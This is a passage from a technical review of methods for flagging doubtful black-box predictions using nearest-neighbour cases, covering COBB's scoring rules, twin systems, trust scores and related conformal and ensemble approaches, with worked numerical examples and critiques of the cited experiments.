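COBB calculates confidence in the case-based answer with a method that William Cheetham developed at General Electric. In *Case-Based Reasoning with Confidence*, Cheetham (2000) wanted a case-based reasoner to report how much users should trust each solution, so that they would know when not to use it.

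The similarity of the closest case can be a misleading measure of confidence. An earlier patent, *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match* (Cuddihy and Cheetham, 1998), illustrates this with malfunctioning machines. A new fault may closely resemble one old fault that a particular repair fixed, but if all the other faults nearby needed a different repair, that other repair is more likely to work. The patent therefore gives each stored case its own curve for converting similarity into confidence, based on the solutions of the cases around it.

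The version in COBB starts with a scale that links error to confidence. An error below 5 per cent is "good" and corresponds to a confidence between 0.75 and 1. An error between 5 and 10 per cent is "questionable" (0.5 to 0.75), and anything larger is "poor" (below 0.5). The system can't know the error of a new answer, so the remaining steps estimate it from signs available when it gives the answer.

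These signs are called indicators. Gates and colleagues chose five, all of which measure support for the solution that the reasoner proposes:

- the similarity of the closest case with that solution
- the number of the *k* closest cases that have it
- the percentage of the *k* closest cases that have it
- the total similarity of those cases to the new problem
- their average similarity to the new problem

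With *k* fixed, the number and the percentage carry the same information. Cheetham also proposed negative indicators, which measure support for some other solution, but COBB does not use them.

An algorithm called C4.5 then builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions about the indicators that predicts whether a case-based answer will be right. The most informative questions come first, so the method keeps the indicators nearest the top of the tree.

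For each of these indicators, the system builds a curve that gives the expected error for any value of the indicator. It removes each training case from the case base in turn, solves it using the others, and records the indicator's value and the size of the error. It then fits a cubic curve to these points and simplifies it into straight lines. The scale converts the expected error into a confidence, and the final confidence is the average over the selected indicators.

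Suppose a new house has a very similar neighbour, and the curve for this indicator gives an expected error of 4 per cent. If confidence falls evenly within each band of the scale, that error corresponds to a confidence of 0.80. If the second indicator gives an expected error of 8 per cent, its confidence is 0.60, and the case-based answer has an overall confidence of 0.70.

Averaging is a debatable choice. General Electric's valuation patent, *Methods and systems for automated property valuation*, by Khedkar, Bonissone and Golibersuch, uses the minimum instead. Its curve for the number of comparable sales gives a reliability of 0 for two sales, 0.75 for seven and 1 for twelve. Another curve gives a reliability of 0 if the adjusted prices of the chosen sales span more than 40 per cent of the house's value. A house might have twelve comparable sales, all very similar to it, whose adjusted prices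 span 50 per cent of its value. The reliabilities for number, similarity and price spread would then be 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.67, but their minimum is 0, which better describes an estimate drawn from such scattered prices.

COBB's reasoner also works without access to the black box's answer. Cheetham and Bonissone's earlier *Method for validating specified prices on real property* takes a price from a person or another estimator and tests it against comparable sales, but it considers only sales within 25 per cent of that price and favours those within 12.5 per cent. If the black box values the house from the first section at 400,000, the search discards every sale below 300,000, including the closest one, which sold for 270,000.

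According to the valuation patent, such a search, given an actual sale price as its target, can find sales that support that price to within about 0.5 per cent. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that can pick a handful of sales from as many as a hundred to match a given price may well be able to support a wrong price almost as closely.

### Three scoring rules

Write $d$ for solution distance and $c$ for confidence in the case-based answer. The simplest of COBB's rules, which Gates and colleagues call naïve, is the absolute difference between the two:

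$$\text{score} = |c - d|$$

When the reasoner is confident, the score is high if the answers are close and low if they are far apart. For example, with a confidence of 0.9, a distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.80, and a distance of 0.9 gives 0.

The score is misleading when the reasoner is unsure. At confidence 0.2 and distance 0.9, a black-box answer scores a high 0.70 for being far from a case-based answer that is itself probably wrong, but both answers could be wrong. At the same confidence, complete disagreement scores 0.8 and complete agreement only 0.2, which is the wrong way round. Gates and colleagues anticipated this problem and included the rule only as a simple baseline.

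The valuation patent avoids this mistake with a cruder method. Besides its merged price, it reports a grade that depends partly on the difference between the network's price and the comparable-sales price, divided by their average. For prices of 400,000 and 310,000, this is about 0.25. The grade is "unreliable" if the disagreement is high or if the estimators' own reliabilities are low, so neither problem could cancel out the other.

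COBB's second rule applies Cheetham's method to the black box. It uses $c$ and $d$ as the indicators, fits a curve from each to the black box's error on the training cases, converts the errors into confidences and averages them. Gates and colleagues call these curves fuzzy preference functions. Their advantage is that the data determine what a given distance means. A distance of 0.1 might be alarming for terraced houses and routine for country estates, and curves fitted to each market could reflect this. However, the network was trained on the answers to these same cases. Unless the operators retrain it without the case in question, its errors there will probably be smaller than on new problems, and the confidences will be too high.

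The third rule is a weighted average of all four ingredients. With $m$ for competence and $a$ for accuracy, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3(1-d) + 0.25\,c + 1.5\,m + 3a}{7.75}$$

The weights came from hill climbing, a search that changes the weights a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve the result.

If competence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.7, the third rule gives an answer with confidence 0.9 and distance 0.1 a score of (2.7 + 0.225 + 0.9 + 2.1) / 7.75, or 0.76. It gives an answer with confidence 0.2 and distance 0.9 a score of (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.9 + 2.1) / 7.75, or 0.43. These scores are much further apart than the 0.80 and 0.70 that the first rule gave the same answers.

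| Confidence in case-based answer | Solution distance | Absolute difference | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

### The weighted average is mostly distance

Of the four kinds of evidence in the weighted average, only distance and case-based confidence can affect the order in which it ranks answers, and distance has twelve times the weight of confidence. Competence and accuracy add the same amount to the numerator for every answer, 3.0 in the example. Competence could affect the ranking if the system measured it separately for each kind of problem.

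Raising case-based confidence from 0 to 1 therefore has the same effect as reducing the distance by about 0.083 (one-twelfth). In the house-price example, where a distance of 1 corresponds to 600,000, that is 50,000, which can still decide close comparisons. A valuation that differs by 72,000 from a case-based answer with confidence 0.3 ranks as slightly more doubtful than one that differs by 90,000 from an answer with confidence 0.9. If most distances in a data set are small, confidence may fairly often reverse the order that distance alone would give, which could explain why Gates and colleagues found that even a small weight on confidence improved the results.

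The fixed terms also make the score a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. With a competence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7, the score always lies between 0.39 and 0.81. An operator who checked every answer scoring below 0.9 would check them all, and with a threshold of 0.3 would check none. The score is useful for ranking answers, but an operator who wants a threshold has to find it by trial on known cases.

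The last two rows of the table are also odd. When the two answers are far apart, a case-based answer with high confidence should cast more doubt on the black box than one with low confidence. The weighted average does the reverse, giving the black box 0.45 when that confidence is high and 0.43 when it is low. On yes-or-no questions, where the distance can only be 0 or 1, a reviewer who started with the lowest scores would first check the black-box answers contradicted by the least confident case-based answers.

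Bayes' rule shows how the two numbers should interact. Suppose that a black box is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, that $c$ is the true probability that the case-based answer is right, and that the two systems' errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the black box is right falls to 68 per cent when $c$ is 0.9, but only to 93 per cent when $c$ is 0.6. If they agree, it rises to 99 per cent when $c$ is 0.9 and 97 per cent when $c$ is 0.6. Confidence should therefore amplify the effect of agreement or disagreement, which a weighted sum cannot do.

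Case-based confidence may help, even though the rule always counts it in the black box's favour, because high confidence is a sign of an easy problem. Where many similar cases have the same solution, the problem is probably easy for the network too. This would raise the black box's score whether or not the two systems agree, and it opposes the Bayesian effect when they disagree. The small weight on confidence may be a compromise between the two effects.

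### The test on four data sets

Gates and colleagues tested the rules on four public data sets in which the answer is a number: computer hardware (209 cases), pupils' performance in Portuguese (649), aerofoils (1,503) and sensor readings from a house (SML, 4,137). The black box was a multi-layer perceptron, a standard type of neural network. The case-based reasoner was as simple as possible. It returned the solution of the closest case without adapting it, and the researchers set its feature weights by hand without fine-tuning them.

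They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. For every part, they ranked the answers by confidence and by the size of the network's error, and measured how well the two rankings matched. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If $g_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$, and there are $n$ answers without ties, it is

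$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i g_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the least trusted answer has the largest error, the next least trusted has the next largest, and so on. A value of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative value means answers with larger errors tend to rank as more trusted.

This suits ranking, but it doesn't show how many serious errors a reviewer would catch. Suppose an appraiser has time to check two of five valuations. One rule puts the two worst errors first and muddles the order of the other three. A second rule puts the second-worst and third-worst errors in the first two places and the worst in third. Both rules can have a correlation of exactly 0.7, but the appraiser would check the worst valuation only under the first.

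For comparison, Gates and colleagues also ranked the answers at random and by case-based confidence alone. The table gives the average correlation in their verbal categories.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Absolute difference | Preference functions | Weighted average | Case-based confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 23.7% | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate, the best of the three | Almost none |
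| Pupils' performance | 97.6% | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate, the best of the three | Almost none |
| Aerofoils | 9.4% | Weakly negative | Very strong | Very strong | Almost none |
| House sensors (SML) | 70.2% | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |

The weighted average was the most dependable rule. It beat both comparisons on three data sets, and on the fourth it did as well as case-based confidence alone. The preference functions matched it on the aerofoil and sensor data but did worse on the other two. The absolute difference did poorly on all but the sensor data, where everything except the random ranking worked.

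The researchers call a rule good if it correlates strongly with error. No rule met that standard on the computer or pupil data, so the method succeeded on two of the four data sets. In one of those successes, combining the ingredients worked no better than using case-based confidence alone.

Gates and colleagues had expected case-based confidence to be a good predictor and were surprised when it failed on the other three data sets. The failure is less surprising in hindsight, because case-based confidence does not depend on the black box's answer. It would be the same whether the network priced the house at 310,000 or at 3 million. It can help only where the same problems are hard for both systems, and on those three data sets there was apparently too little overlap for it to be useful.

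The researchers concluded that the indicators work well in combination, but showing this would require a comparison with a ranking by distance alone, which the experiment didn't include. The weighted average is close to that ranking, so distance probably accounts for most of the result. The researchers report that case-based confidence added something, but they don't say how much.

The choice of weights is another reason for caution. Gates and colleagues do not say which data they used for the hill climbing, and if it included the test cases, the results are somewhat inflated. The effect is probably small, because only the ratio between the weights for distance and confidence affects the ranking, and they used the same ratio for all four data sets. Tuning a single ratio leaves little room for overfitting. The weights for competence and accuracy are harder to explain. Neither can change a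 rank correlation within a test, so if the hill climbing was meant to improve that correlation, it gave no basis for choosing 1.5 and 3.0 over any other values.

### Why distance works best when the black box is poor

The strongest evidence for preferring COBB's rules to case-based confidence comes from the aerofoil data, on which the network was right only 9.4 per cent of the time. Gates and colleagues present this as encouraging, since it shows that the scores can work even when the black box is inaccurate, but the network's inaccuracy may be the reason they work.

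Let $e_B$ be the error in the black box's answer and $e_C$ the error in the case-based answer, each with a plus or minus sign. Both systems are estimating the same true value, which cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. Apart from scaling, the solution distance is therefore

$$|e_B - e_C|$$

If the case-based reasoner is nearly perfect, $e_C$ is close to zero and the distance is about the size of the black box's error. Ranking answers by distance then ranks them almost perfectly by error, but nobody needs the ranking because the case-based answer is already better. If the black box is much more accurate than the case-based reasoner, $e_B$ is usually small and the distance mostly measures the case-based reasoner's mistakes.

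Under simple assumptions, the size of this effect has an exact formula. Suppose that the two errors are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_C$. The correlation between the squared distance and the black box's squared error is then

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

The correlation is 0.8 when the case-based reasoner's errors are typically half the size of the black box's, 0.5 when they are the same size, and 0.2 when they are twice the size. These are ordinary correlations of squares, so they are not directly comparable with COBB's rank correlations, but both fall as the case-based reasoner gets worse. Real problems also differ in difficulty, which can raise the figures, and the two systems may tend to err in the same direction, which can lower them.

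The aerofoil result fits this formula if the case-based reasoner was clearly better than the network. In Leake's later work, a network did best on an aerofoil data set, which suggests that a better network was possible. A better network would have made smaller errors, and the correlation might have been smaller too. The pupil data came closest to the intended use, with a network that was right 97.6 per cent of the time, and there the correlation was only weak to moderate. The computer data fit the pattern less well, since the network was poor but the correlation was still low. Perhaps the case-based reasoner was poor there too, as it had fewer than 200 cases and could not adapt them.

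The accuracy figures depend on how close an answer has to be to count as right, and Gates and colleagues do not give that threshold. A figure of 9.4 per cent could therefore reflect a bad network, a strict threshold or both.

A pairing can still be useful when the correlation is weak. On the pupil data, the network's answers were unacceptable in only about 16 of the 649 cases. The rank correlation depended mainly on the order of the other cases, which would not matter to a reviewer. The correlation would have been much the same whether the scores picked out all of the unacceptable answers or none of them.

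Large errors are also easier to find than small ones. Suppose that a black box is normally within 10,000 of the true price and a case-based reasoner is always within 40,000. Their answers normally differ by at most 50,000, so flagging only larger differences raises no false alarms on the black box's ordinary answers. If the black box makes an error of 150,000, the two answers are at least 110,000 apart and the error is flagged, as any error above 90,000 is certain to be. An error of 30,000, three times the black box's usual limit, can easily go unflagged. A case-based reasoner can therefore be less accurate than the black box and still catch its large errors, as long as they are larger than the reasoner's own usual errors.

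### What COBB did not test

COBB is meant to check a strong black box with a weaker case-based reasoner. Gates and colleagues planned to examine this situation, but none of their four data sets produced it, and they left it for later work. The experiment therefore shows that distance from a case-based answer can track a network's errors, but not that it does so where the pairing would be most useful.

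Gates and colleagues also did not compare COBB with the network's own uncertainty. They leave a comparison with networks that rate their own predictions to future work. The network in the test gives only a single number for each problem, but an operator can estimate uncertainty in other ways, for example by training several networks and seeing how much their answers differ. This needs no case base and may catch many of the same errors. In the same year, Weerts and colleagues compared a neighbour-based score with a classifier's own confidence, though the score was designed to predict how far a user would believe the classifier.

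The experiment also involved no reviewers. It ends with a ranking, so it doesn't show whether people who see a low score and a conflicting past case then correct the answer. Some of the same researchers later turned to how people respond to cases. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake complain that researchers have done little to assess how well explanations of case-based reasoning perform. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson then ran a user study on how to present cases, reported in *Cases are King*. Both papers concern explanations of a case-based reasoner's own decisions. Neither repeats the COBB experiment, and no one else seems to have published a replication.

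Gates and colleagues propose that an operator begin with a calibration phase to find out whether the method suits a particular problem. The operator could take a few hundred past answers whose outcomes are known, rank them once by distance and once by the network's own uncertainty, and count how many serious errors fall among the answers that reviewers would have time to check under each ranking.

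## Experiments with nearest neighbours: twin systems and trust scores

Gates and colleagues chose COBB's feature weights by hand, and those weights determined which past case counted as the closest. Other researchers have taken the weights from the black box or measured distances inside it. Most of their experiments concern classification, where the answer is a category. Some compare a neighbour-based score with the model's own confidence, which Gates and colleagues did not do.

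### Two measures of similarity

Suppose a black box prices a new house at 400,000, and the case base contains two houses to compare it with. Two features describe each house, and both range from 0 to 1.

| | Size | Sea view | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New house | 0.3 | 0.6 | unknown |
| Sale A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 300,000 |
| Sale B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 410,000 |

If both features count equally, A is closer to the new house (a difference of 0.2, against 0.3 for B), and A's price suggests that 400,000 is far too high. But if the black box gives a sea view three times as much weight as size, and the search uses the same weights, A's difference grows to 0.6 and the closest case becomes B, whose price supports the 400,000.

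Equal weights raise a false alarm if buyers really do pay that much for a view, because B is then the fair comparison. But if the black box exaggerates the value of a view, A is the fair comparison, and borrowing the black box's weights hides the error. Independent weights can expose such an error, but they may give too much influence to features that hardly matter. The practical reason for borrowing weights is that this problem gets worse as the number of features grows. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, a plain comparison of raw values is often useless.

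### How a twin borrows the network's weights

Twin systems explain a network's answers with similar past cases and, by definition, use the network's weights to do so. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 papers and found 34 that met the definition, describing 21 different systems. The definition excludes some systems that come closer to checking the network's answers, such as forecasters of sea temperature and oil spills in which the network and the case-based reasoner both make predictions and the system monitors the accuracy of both.

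A South Korean group built the earliest twins around 1999, mostly using global weights, which are the same for every problem. One of the group's methods sets a feature to zero in each training case and averages the resulting change in the network's prediction.

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) calculated separate feature weights for each problem. Their example is a network that predicts a person's blood alcohol from weight, gender, food, the amount drunk and the time spent drinking. The system makes artificial variants of the person by changing one feature at a time, and gets the network's prediction for each variant. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, in which the variants most like the original count most. The size of each coefficient shows how strongly the prediction depends on that feature for people like this one,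 and the system uses these sizes as weights when it searches for real cases. For a man who had drunk nothing, the amount drunk was the only feature that mattered, because body weight makes no difference when there is no alcohol to dilute.

The coefficients also help to explain why a retrieved case has a different outcome. For a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted an alcohol level of 26. The retrieved case was a man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21, and the system explained that the smaller amount and the longer time both lower the level. Nugent and Cunningham found such explanations convincing, but they give only examples and no test of accuracy.

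An explanation of this kind is a poor check on the figure of 26. Let $f$ be the network, $q$ the new problem, $x$ the stored case and $y$ its recorded outcome. If the linear model is accurate over the distance between $q$ and $x$, correcting the recorded outcome with the network's own coefficients gives $y + f(q) - f(x)$. The gap between the network's answer and this corrected case is then

$$f(q) - \bigl[y + f(q) - f(x)\bigr] = f(x) - y$$

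This is the network's error on the stored case, and the comparison no longer includes the new answer. The check shows only whether the network was right about a neighbour, which it probably was if it trained on that neighbour.

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) compare cases by what each feature contributed to the network's output. In a linear model, a feature with value $x_i$ and weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. Their method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), looks for cases with similar contributions rather than similar values. For example, if the same sea view adds 60,000 to a network's price for a villa but 10,000 to its price for a basement flat, COLE treats the two homes as very different in this respect. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so COLE estimates the contributions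 by tracing the output back through the network's layers. Kenny and Keane tried three techniques for this, and DeepLIFT gave the best results.

### What the fidelity figures measure

Kenny and Keane compared weighting methods by fidelity, which is how often a nearest-neighbour search gave the same answer as the network on test data. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The local linear model is Nugent and Cunningham's method.

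| Data | Equal weights | Local linear model | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 board positions | 81.2 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| Nursery applications | 79.0 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| Credit defaults | 97.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Breast cancer | 89.5 | 93.0 | 98.3 |
| Average of seven tabular data sets | 91.1 | 93.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, network trained for the test | 81.1 | not tested | 99.7 |
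| CIFAR-10 photographs, large pre-trained network | 70.5 | not tested | 98.4 |

COLE imitated the networks very closely, even on photographs, where the equal-weight search already used features the network had extracted. The local linear model averaged slightly less than two global methods (94.4 and 94.9 per cent), so calculating weights separately for each problem does not always improve results.

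The figures are high partly because Kenny and Keane removed from the case base every training case that the network had misclassified. This suited their purpose, which was to compare weights, and they report that agreement fell when they kept those cases but the order of the methods hardly changed. For checking the network's answers, though, the misclassified cases are the most valuable. Without them, every remaining case has the label that the network would give it, so the search can only return cases that the network classified correctly.

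High fidelity also puts a ceiling on what disagreement can catch. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 answers and its twin agrees with it on 990. Even if all ten disagreements are errors, the other 90 errors pass, and the error rate among accepted answers falls only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. In general, the share of errors that a twin can flag is at most

$$\frac{1 - \text{fidelity}}{\text{error rate of the black box}}$$

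In one of Kenny and Keane's illustrations, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin's three nearest cases were all 0s that looked rather like 6s. These cases explain the mistake well, but a system that compared the network's answer with the twin's would have counted them as support for the wrong answer.

### What the neighbours' true labels add

A twin can still expose errors if its case base keeps the network's past mistakes. Suppose (this part is invented) that the five nearest cases to the misread 6 are three real 0s and two 6s that the network also read as 0s. A majority vote gives 0, so the twin agrees with the network and raises no flag. But the network misread two of the five cases it treats as most like this one, which is alarming if it misreads only one digit in a hundred overall. A system that also checked the network's record on the neighbours would flag the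 answer.

Taking the similarity measure from the network is an advantage here, because the aim is to find problems that the network handles in the same way. But the method needs stored cases that the network got wrong, and a network usually makes few mistakes on its own training data. An operator should therefore build this case base from problems with known outcomes that the network did not train on.

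### A twin that backed almost everything

Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built a twin that reports whether its prediction matches the black box's. It has a separate case base for each class, with feature weights from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. The system retrieves the case most similar to the query from each case base, then selects the most similar of these. If the selected case belongs to the class that the black box predicted, the system shows it as a supportive explanation, and otherwise as a contrastive one. The selected case's similarity to the query serves as a confidence score.

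Bayrak and Bach call the share of black-box answers that the twin backs its support. They argue that support should roughly match the black box's accuracy, and measure the mismatch as

$$\text{rigidity} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{support}}{\text{accuracy}}\right|$$

The ideal rigidity is 0. They tested the system on a depression questionnaire for students, on people's use of an app for back pain, and on wine quality. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. Each contrastive explanation can expose at most one error, so any errors in excess of the number of contrastive explanations must have received support.

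| Data set | Answers tested | Black box accuracy | Answers backed | Answers contradicted | Errors | Errors backed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 21 | 24% | 10 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| App use | 69 | 58% | 48 | 21 | 29 | 8 |
| Wine quality | 1,950 | about 77% | 1,930 | 20 | about 450 | about 430 |

On the wine data, the twin contradicted only 20 answers, so it missed at least 95 per cent of the errors. Bayrak and Bach recognise that 1,930 is too many and that the twin and the network seem to behave alike, and they leave the problem to later work. (Their reported rigidity of 0.22 for this data set is simply support minus accuracy. By their own formula it would be about 0.29.)

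Low rigidity would not have shown that the twin was a good check either, because rigidity compares two totals and does not depend on which answers the twin contradicts. If a black box is right on 800 of 1,000 answers, a twin that agrees with exactly those 800 has a rigidity of 0. A twin that agrees with all 200 errors and 600 of the right answers also has a rigidity of 0, although all 200 of its contradictions are false alarms.

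### Calculating a trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a measure that needs nothing from the black box except its predicted class. For a new problem $x$, the trust score is

$$\xi = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest case of any other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest case of the predicted class}}$$

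Despite its name, it is a form of computed confidence and does not measure anyone's trust.

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 30,000 and debts of 30,000, and we measure distances in units of 10,000. The nearest borrower who defaulted had the same income and debts of 50,000, so the distance is 2. The nearest one who repaid had an income of 70,000 and no debts, so the distance is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}$, or 5. If the black box predicts repayment, the trust score is 2/5, or 0.4. If it predicts default, the score is 5/2, or 2.5. A score below 1 means that a reasoner copying the nearest case would disagree with the black box, and the size of the score shows how wide the margin is.

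One bad record could distort the trust score. Suppose a clerk has entered a defaulted loan as repaid, and the borrower had an income of 30,000 and debts of 40,000. The nearest "repaid" case is then only 1 away, and the score for a prediction of repayment rises from 0.4 to 2. To guard against such records, Jiang and colleagues first remove a fixed share of each class, choosing the cases furthest from others of the same class. This filter would probably remove the misrecorded loan, because few repaid loans are near it. It could also remove a genuine but rare kind of case, so the operator has to choose the share carefully. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation.

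### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the black box with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the recorded features. With enough data, a trust score far enough below 1 means the black box disagrees with this classifier, and a score far enough above 1 means it agrees. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores near 1.

A black box can agree with the ideal classifier and still be wrong. If 60 per cent of applicants with a certain file repay, the ideal classifier predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong for 40 per cent of them. A black box that does the same can get a high trust score for all of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a low score as a sign that the classifier is making an unreasonable decision.

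Most of the theorem's assumptions are technical. Each class must have examples, and its typical cases must form a region with reasonably regular edges, though some scattered noise is allowed. The most important assumption in practice is that a problem clearly closer to one class's region than to another's is more likely to belong to the closer class. This restates, in terms of distance, the premise that similar problems have similar solutions. The theorem does not apply where this assumption fails.

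"Enough data" can also mean an impossible amount. Jiang and colleagues bound the error in locating each class's region, and one term of the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $D$ the number of features. Halving that term takes $2^{2D}$ times as many cases, which is 16 times for two features and about a million times for ten. Fewer cases are needed if the features are closely related, because $D$ can then be the smaller number of ways in which the cases vary. Photographs of faces, for example, have thousands of pixels but differ in far fewer ways.

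### Where it beat the model's own confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small public data sets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They ranked the answers once by trust score and once by the classifier's confidence, and counted how many of the highest-ranked answers were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The trust score did better than the classifier's confidence throughout. It also did better than a similar ratio that ignored the classifier's answer and compared the distances to the two nearest classes, which suggests that the score does more than pick out problems near a border between classes.

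When Jiang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits for longer, its accuracy rose and the trust score's advantage over the network's own confidence shrank. This is a drawback for pairing a black box with a case-based reasoner, since the black box is supposed to be the more accurate of the two.

On larger image collections, the trust score offered little or no improvement. The networks were right on 99 per cent of handwritten digits, 95 per cent of house numbers and 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Jiang and colleagues call the outcome "essentially a negative result". The network there was only 70 per cent accurate, so high accuracy can't explain that failure. One possible reason is that they measured distances in the network's last layers, which the network also uses to calculate its confidence. The two scores would then be based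 on much the same information, as with a twin. Using different layers made little difference.

### Combining neighbours with confidence

A neighbour score that cannot replace the model's confidence may still be useful alongside it. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) presents NeighborAgg, which calculates a single score from a problem's neighbours and the classifier's output. In a test on credit-card defaults with logistic regression, it generally lowered the scores of misclassified customers, and lowered them most for those with many close neighbours. This makes sense, because a conflict with many close cases is better evidence of an error than a conflict with a few distant ones.

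Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, use the trust score to improve conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The guarantee holds only on average. If 90 per cent of patients are easy to diagnose, a system can meet a 90 per cent target by including the right diagnosis for all of them and missing it for everyone else.

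The standard method decides which answers to include by comparing each with a single threshold, set using problems with known outcomes. Kaur and colleagues found that its misses are concentrated where the network is confident and wrong. They wanted to adjust the threshold according to the network's confidence and the rank it gives the right answer, but that rank isn't known in advance. They therefore replace the rank with the trust score and adjust the threshold using confidence and trust score jointly.

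They grouped test problems by confidence and by the position of the right answer, and measured how far each group was from 90 per cent. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the average gap fell from 33 to 24 percentage points, but the average set grew from 4.3 answers to 22.4. A simpler version, with a separate threshold for each combination of confidence and trust score, reduced the gap by almost as much with sets averaging 7.2 answers. On an unevenly distributed collection of photographs of places, the full method reduced both the gap, from 13.2 points to 11.8, and the average set size, from 43 answers to 37.

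The gain was small in the medical test, which used photographs of 114 skin conditions. For the skin type on which the standard method did worst, the share of sets containing the right diagnosis rose from 86 to 87 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The average set grew from 27 conditions to 30, and both are probably too long to be useful to a doctor.

When the sets are used for checking, a long one flags the answer for review, so longer sets mean more reviews. The ImageNet result therefore involves the usual trade-off between missed errors and extra checking. The main results compare the method only with the standard one and the simpler version, and both new versions use confidence as well as the trust score, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would remain without the neighbours.

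### Confidence and ensembles as rivals

Some alternatives to a neighbour check need no case base. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, compared several such scores on a difficult chemistry problem, identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum. Their model ranks candidate molecules, and the scores are used to decide when to accept the top candidates without an expert's review. The simplest scores were the model's confidence in its first choice and the gap between its first and second choices. Others measured the uncertainty in the combined predictions of several versions of the model. A third group measured how far the spectrum was from the training spectra in the network's internal representation.

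The best score overall was the total uncertainty across several versions of the model about which candidate was right. The model's own confidence also worked well and took much less computation. Scores based on the molecule's individual building blocks were poor at predicting whether the right molecule came first, but good at predicting errors in the building blocks themselves. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that a score should measure uncertainty about the same thing that counts as an error. Distance from the training data does not, because it measures how unusual the problem is, regardless of the answer.

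Ensembles have a drawback too, because the operator usually has to train several networks. Rabanser avoids this by saving copies of one network at different stages of training and combining their predictions, and reports results as good as those of the best existing methods. Another common remedy is calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking of answers. If it turns every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.8 into 0.6, a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers still checks them in the same order.

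Rabanser's work also supports using an independent case base. It shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty signals to hide errors, or to withhold service from chosen people, while keeping its accuracy high. A bank that buys a credit model could calculate trust scores from its own loan records, needing only predictions from the model, and the seller could not alter the distances.

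### Unfamiliar inputs

The trust score divides one distance by another, which discards how far away the nearest case is, information that seems well suited to recognising unfamiliar problems. A house that is 1 unit from the nearest case of the predicted class and 2 from any other scores 2, and so does a converted windmill at distances of 10 and 20. As a problem gets further from all the cases, its score approaches 1. If the nearest cases of two classes are 3 units apart, a problem 100 units from one of them must be between 97 and 103 from the other, so its score lies between 0.97 and 1.03. An ordinary problem on the border between two classes also scores about 1, although it may have hundreds of close neighbours.

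Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust scores could help to detect when incoming problems have changed since training, but their experiments don't test this. The ratio is probably poorly suited to this, and the plain distance to the nearest case is a more direct measure. COBB's case-based confidence also keeps some information about distance, because it depends partly on similarity.

Plain distance measured inside the network can miss differences that the network doesn't represent. A network that has learned nothing about sails and round walls may place the windmill next to a cottage of the same size. Distance measured in the recorded features would reveal the difference if someone had recorded the building's shape.

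Distance from known cases is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. The chemistry benchmark that Jürgens and colleagues used is split so that similar molecules don't appear in both the training and test data, which means the model has to identify molecules unlike those it has seen. Distance was not the best score overall, even though this split ought to favour it. One reason may be that when most test problems are unfamiliar, unfamiliarity does little to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Another may be that different molecules made of the same atoms can produce nearly identical spectra, so a spectrum can be close to a known one and still be ambiguous.

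Methods with guaranteed error rates do not solve the problem either. Jürgens and colleagues use a method that sets an acceptance threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. It works with any score, including one from a case base, and a bad score only makes the system accept fewer answers. But this guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, assumes that new problems come from the same mix as the ones used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds if, for example, a system that values terraced houses starts to receive windmills.

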